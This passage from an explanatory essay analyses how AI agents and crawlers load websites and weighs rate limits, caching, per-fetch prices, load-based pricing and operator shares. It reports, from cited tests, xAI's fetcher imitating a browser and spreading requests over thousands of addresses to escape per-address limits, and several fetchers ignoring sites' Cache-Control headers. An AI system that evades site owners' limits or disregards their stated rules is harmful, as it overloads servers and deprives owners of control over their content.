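Suppose the hotel guide allows ten requests a second per API key, as NCBI does. If 500 agents each have a key and send two requests a second, each uses a fifth of its allowance, so the token bucket would not refuse any of their requests. Together they would send 1,000 requests a second, ten times what the guide's server can handle.

The owner could divide the server's 100 pages a second by 500 and allow each key one request every five seconds. That is safe, but on a quiet night 20 agents could request only four pages a second between them, leaving 96% of the capacity idle. If another 500 agents signed up, together they could overload the server again.

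An owner can also promise more than the server can deliver and rely on customers not all coming at once. Suppose each of the 500 agents is active 4% of the time, independently of the others. On average, 20 are active and send 40 requests a second. The server is overloaded only when more than 50 are active, which would almost never happen. But if news of a cheap flight leads 200 people to send their agents in the same minute, those agents request 400 pages a second, because a quota per key doesn't limit how many agents are active at once.

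### Whose requests to count together

The owner can count requests in larger groups, but each grouping has its own gaps:

| Requests counted together | What the limit can stop | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| From one IP address | One busy machine | An operator with many addresses |
| From one network | An operator that rents from one cloud company | An operator spread over many networks |
| With one key | One registered client | Many clients with a key each |
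| From one operator | All of a company's agents together | Operators that hide who they are, and many small operators together |
| To the whole service | Any overload | Nothing, but it doesn't show whose requests to refuse |

In the tests by Chen and colleagues, xAI's fetcher sent 8,286 requests from 7,774 addresses on about 1,260 networks. That averages barely more than one request per address and fewer than seven per network. Almost any limit per address or network that human visitors could tolerate would have let all these requests through. OpenAI's requests came from 235 addresses on a single Microsoft network, and Anthropic's came from 47 addresses on Google and Amazon networks. A site owner could cap requests from those networks, but the cap would also apply to the cloud companies' other customers.

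Counting by operator would avoid that problem for OpenAI and Anthropic, whose fetchers give their names and could sign their requests. It would miss xAI's fetcher as long as that fetcher imitates a browser. Only a count of all requests to the service includes every client. But the service may then refuse some clients because of other clients' traffic, as arXiv did in June 2026.

### One fetch, many answers

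A price per fetch has a different gap, because AI companies keep copies of pages and can reuse them without fetching again. Chen and colleagues used one account to ask each service about a page, then used another account to ask about a different code hidden on the same page. If the second answer was correct and their server had received no new request, the service must have used a stored copy. The OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI APIs did this in every completed trial. Among the consumer apps, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral's assistant always shared copies between accounts, and Grok sometimes did. The DeepSeek, Qwen and Meta apps fetched the page again.

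A site can use the `Cache-Control` header to state how long others may reuse a copy of a page. Chen's group tried 19 settings. OpenAI reused its copy for about 30 minutes under all of them, and xAI never refetched a page during the 80-minute test. Anthropic also ignored the header at first. From 17 October 2026, it refetched the researchers' `no-store` pages for every question but still reused pages with other restrictions.

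At the minimum price of $0.001 a fetch, a copy used in 200 answers earns the page's owner $0.000005 an answer, or half a cent for a thousand answers. If OpenAI fetched a page every 30 minutes all day, the owner would earn 4.8 cents from 48 fetches, whether people asked about the page 200 or 200,000 times. According to the guide to payment models that Rijo describes, this is the main limit of charging for access.

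If people asked about the page 10,000 times a day, the same reuse would let the server send it only 48 times. That helps an owner who worries about server load, but an owner who depends on a fee for each fetch would prefer that nobody stored copies. Under Anthropic's new policy, such an owner could mark every page `no-store` and collect a fee for each question, which would give the owner a reason to create traffic.

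The operator has the opposite incentive, because keeping copies longer saves money, although it makes answers more outdated. Even without a price, answers can already be outdated. When Chen and colleagues asked about public counters that only go up, xAI's answers were typically about eight hours behind and Anthropic's about eleven.

A price per fetch would discourage some waste. xAI's fetcher sent a median of six requests for one question, so at the minimum price each question about a new page would cost xAI 0.6 cents instead of 0.1. But a fetcher that looks like a person's browser isn't charged.

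### What a request costs

Bots' requests are often expensive because they miss the cache, as at Wikimedia. They can also make other visitors' requests more expensive.

Many CDNs, including Cloudflare's, make room for new pages by discarding the page that has gone unread the longest. Suppose a cache holds 1,000 pages of equal size and someone reads the guide's Lisbon page every ten minutes. If a crawler fetches 1,000 other pages between two of those reads, the cache discards the Lisbon page to hold pages the crawler may never request again, and the next reader has to wait for the origin server.

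*Rethinking Web Cache Design for the AI Era* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes a laboratory test on a prototype CDN based on Wikimedia's design. Chen and colleagues report that cache misses doubled at 25% AI traffic and tripled at 100%.

These two figures suggest that AI traffic did more than add its own misses. Suppose people's requests miss the cache 10% of the time. AI traffic alone would then miss 30% of the time. If the two kinds of traffic didn't affect each other, a mixture that is one quarter AI requests would miss 15% of the time, but the doubled rate is 20%. Some of the extra misses probably came from people requesting pages that AI requests had pushed out of the cache. Others may have come from the AI clients, because fewer clients have fewer chances to reuse each other's cached copies.

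With the same assumed rates, a site that receives 75 human requests a second sends 7.5 of them to the origin. If 25 AI requests a second arrive as well, the origin gets 20 requests a second in total. Traffic to the site has grown by a third, but the origin now handles more than two and a half times as many requests.

The effect measured in live traffic has been milder so far. Wildani and Ahmad report in *Why we're rethinking cache for the AI era* that AI crawlers clearly lowered the share of requests that one machine in Cloudflare's network could answer from its cache, but they call the impact "relatively limited". They also modelled agents that search repeatedly to improve an answer, and found that 70% to 100% of the pages an agent opened in each round were new. If real agents behave like this, most of their requests will gain little from copies cached for the same task.

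### Charging for the harm to others

The economist Arthur Pigou argued in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920) for taxing activities that harm people who have no part in them, such as running a factory whose smoke dirties the neighbours' washing. If the tax equals the harm, the owner will keep running the factory only if the gain is greater than the harm.

William Vickrey applied this reasoning to crowding in the early 1950s, when he proposed that New York's subway charge more at busy times and on busy routes. The right fare depends on how many others are travelling, because an extra passenger hardly affects anyone on a nearly empty train but makes a full one less comfortable for everyone and may delay the doors.

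A simple model from queueing theory shows how quickly the cost of one more request can rise. Suppose a server handles requests one at a time, at an average of C a second, and λ requests arrive each second at random. If handling times also vary at random, the average request takes 1/(C − λ) seconds, including the wait. Each additional request delays the others by a total of λ/(C − λ)² seconds. For a server that can handle 100 requests a second, and people who value their time at $18 an hour, or half a cent a second, the results are:

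| Requests arriving a second | Total delay to others from one more | Charge equal to that delay |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.02 seconds | $0.0001 |
| 90 | 0.9 seconds | $0.0045 |
| 99 | 99 seconds | $0.495 |

A flat price of $0.001 is ten times too high when the server is half busy. It covers less than a quarter of the harm at 90 requests a second, and about one five-hundredth at 99. Real servers handle many requests at once, so the exact amounts would differ, but their delays also rise steeply near capacity.

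A flat price is also the same whether or not the page was in the cache. An owner can correct for this by charging more for pages that need work from the origin, which Cloudflare's newer pricing for individual requests allows. But publishers who want to earn money from their writing have a reason to set prices by what a page is worth to an AI company. A single price can't both pay the author fairly and reflect the load, because a popular news article may be worth a lot and take little work to deliver, while an old forum thread may be worth little and require several database searches.

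### Shares for operators and prices that rise

An owner can combine a cap on all AI traffic with a share for each operator. Suppose the hotel guide reserves 60 of its 100 pages a second for people and divides the other 40 among three AI companies that want 100, 10 and 5. An equal share would be 13.3 pages a second. Two companies want less than that, so they get their 10 and 5, and the third gets the remaining 25. The total stays at 40 no matter how many agents the companies run, and all the capacity reserved for AI is used.

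Each company can then divide its share among its agents. Unlike the guide's operator, the company knows which questions are urgent and which agents need the same page. It would also have a reason to keep copies, because reusing a stored page doesn't count against its share.

Deciding who counts as an operator is the hard part. An equal division gives a company with a million users the same share as a student with one user, and a company could ask for a second share under a new domain. Setting shares by number of users would reduce the first problem, but the guide can't check those numbers. Fetchers that imitate browsers would use the 60 pages reserved for people.

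Prices that rise with load don't require such a division. A training crawler could wait until night, when pages cost less, leaving evening capacity for agents whose users need an answer then.

But many clients may wait for the same price. If they all return when it falls below a cent, they cause a new surge, much as they would when a quota resets. A small change in price may also have little effect on users' agents, since someone who values an hour at $18 would pay up to five cents to save ten seconds. And an owner who earns more when the server is crowded has less reason to buy a bigger one.

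The economist Martin Weitzman showed in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) that fixing a quantity works better than setting a price when harm rises steeply and the regulator is unsure how people will respond to the price. Both conditions apply to a server near its limit. An owner who charges by load would therefore still need a cap in case the price was too low to prevent overload.

### Paying for answers and marking requests

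Pay per use is better suited to paying authors, because a page that is stored once and used in 200 answers could earn 200 payments. But it doesn't limit fetches, so the owner would need a separate fetch limit or charge. With pay per use and a fetch limit or charge together, an operator that kept copies would save on fetches without reducing the author's income.

This arrangement depends on an honest count of answers. The owner's log records only fetches, and a fetch doesn't show that the fetched version reached the person whose question triggered it. In Chen and colleagues' tests, after a page had changed or recovered from an error, OpenAI's fetcher collected the new version but the answer still used the old one in about 60% of follow-up questions.

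To manage server overload, Chen and colleagues suggest a header that marks each request as essential or exploratory. An agent comparing hotels might mark its request for tonight's room price as essential and its requests for ten background articles as exploratory. When busy, the server would answer the first request and delay the others. This could spare users most of the inconvenience of a cap.

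But an operator would have an incentive to mark all its requests as essential. The owner could limit how many essential requests each operator can make, or charge more for them, but both again require identifying the operator. Agents also can't always tell in advance which page will contain the answer.

A CDN can make a coarser distinction without asking about each request, because crawlers that collect training data rarely need a fast response. Wildani and Ahmad propose delaying these crawlers when the system is under load and serving them from slower storage. This would work for crawlers that identify themselves, and it would do their operators little harm.

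### Sharing copies more widely

Wildani and Ahmad also propose changing how caches choose what to discard. Newer methods such as SIEVE and S3-FIFO quickly drop a page that nobody requests a second time, so a crawler's 1,000 pages would be less likely to push out the Lisbon page. In early experiments, these methods seemed to keep people's hit rate the same with or without AI traffic. They expect a separate cache for AI traffic to work best in the longer term. Neither change stops the crawler's own misses from reaching the origin, so the origin could still be overloaded even though people would get their stored pages quickly.

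Many requests are unnecessary because the page hasn't changed. Web software can ask a server to send a page only if it has changed since a given date. If it hasn't, the server sends a short reply instead. Chen and colleagues never saw the API fetchers of OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI do this, though the fetchers could start without any new standard. Conroy describes a Cloudflare research programme that would tell search crawlers which pages have changed, so that they could skip the unchanged ones.

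AI companies could also share copies of the pages they fetch. *Semantics Delivery Network* proposes a common store that serves many organisations' agents, so a page fetched for one would be available to the rest. The store might also reuse results for similar questions. If ten companies each fetch the same page every half hour, a common store could cut 480 fetches a day to 48.

The savings would be smallest for the pages that cause the most trouble. If only one agent reads a page, once a year, there are no other readers to share the copy, and even according to the proposal, a store built from past questions would serve such pages poorly. Prices and news can't stay in the store for long. A store that learns from one customer's searches might also reveal to others what that customer is working on, and a store that favours previously useful pages might keep serving outdated answers.

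### Measurements that are missing

To find out which of these repairs protects a server, researchers would need to know how much work each request caused, whether it missed the cache, when it arrived and which operator sent it. CDNs and site owners have much of this information, but daily averages would hide the busy minutes that matter. As Chen and colleagues point out, only AI companies know how many answers each stored copy serves. Outsiders can't calculate what an author earns per answer or how many visits the copy prevented without that number.

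A CDN could run a trial that randomly assigns several thousand similar sites to a limit per client, a total cap divided among operators, a flat price, or a price that rises with load. It would then compare the groups on the origin's load in its busiest minutes and the delay for human readers. The CDN would also have to measure traffic that appears to come from ordinary browsers, because a crawler that is asked to pay may return posing as a browser.

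Conroy says Cloudflare plans to publish what it learns about reducing unnecessary crawling, including the effect on servers. That would show how much traffic comes from checking unchanged pages, but not how operators respond to quotas or prices.

Even a randomized trial could mislead if agents can choose between the sites in it. If an agent switches from a hotel guide that charges to a free one, the price seems to have prevented a visit, when the visit just went to another guide. The CDN could reduce this error by applying the same rule to every hotel guide in a region and comparing regions.
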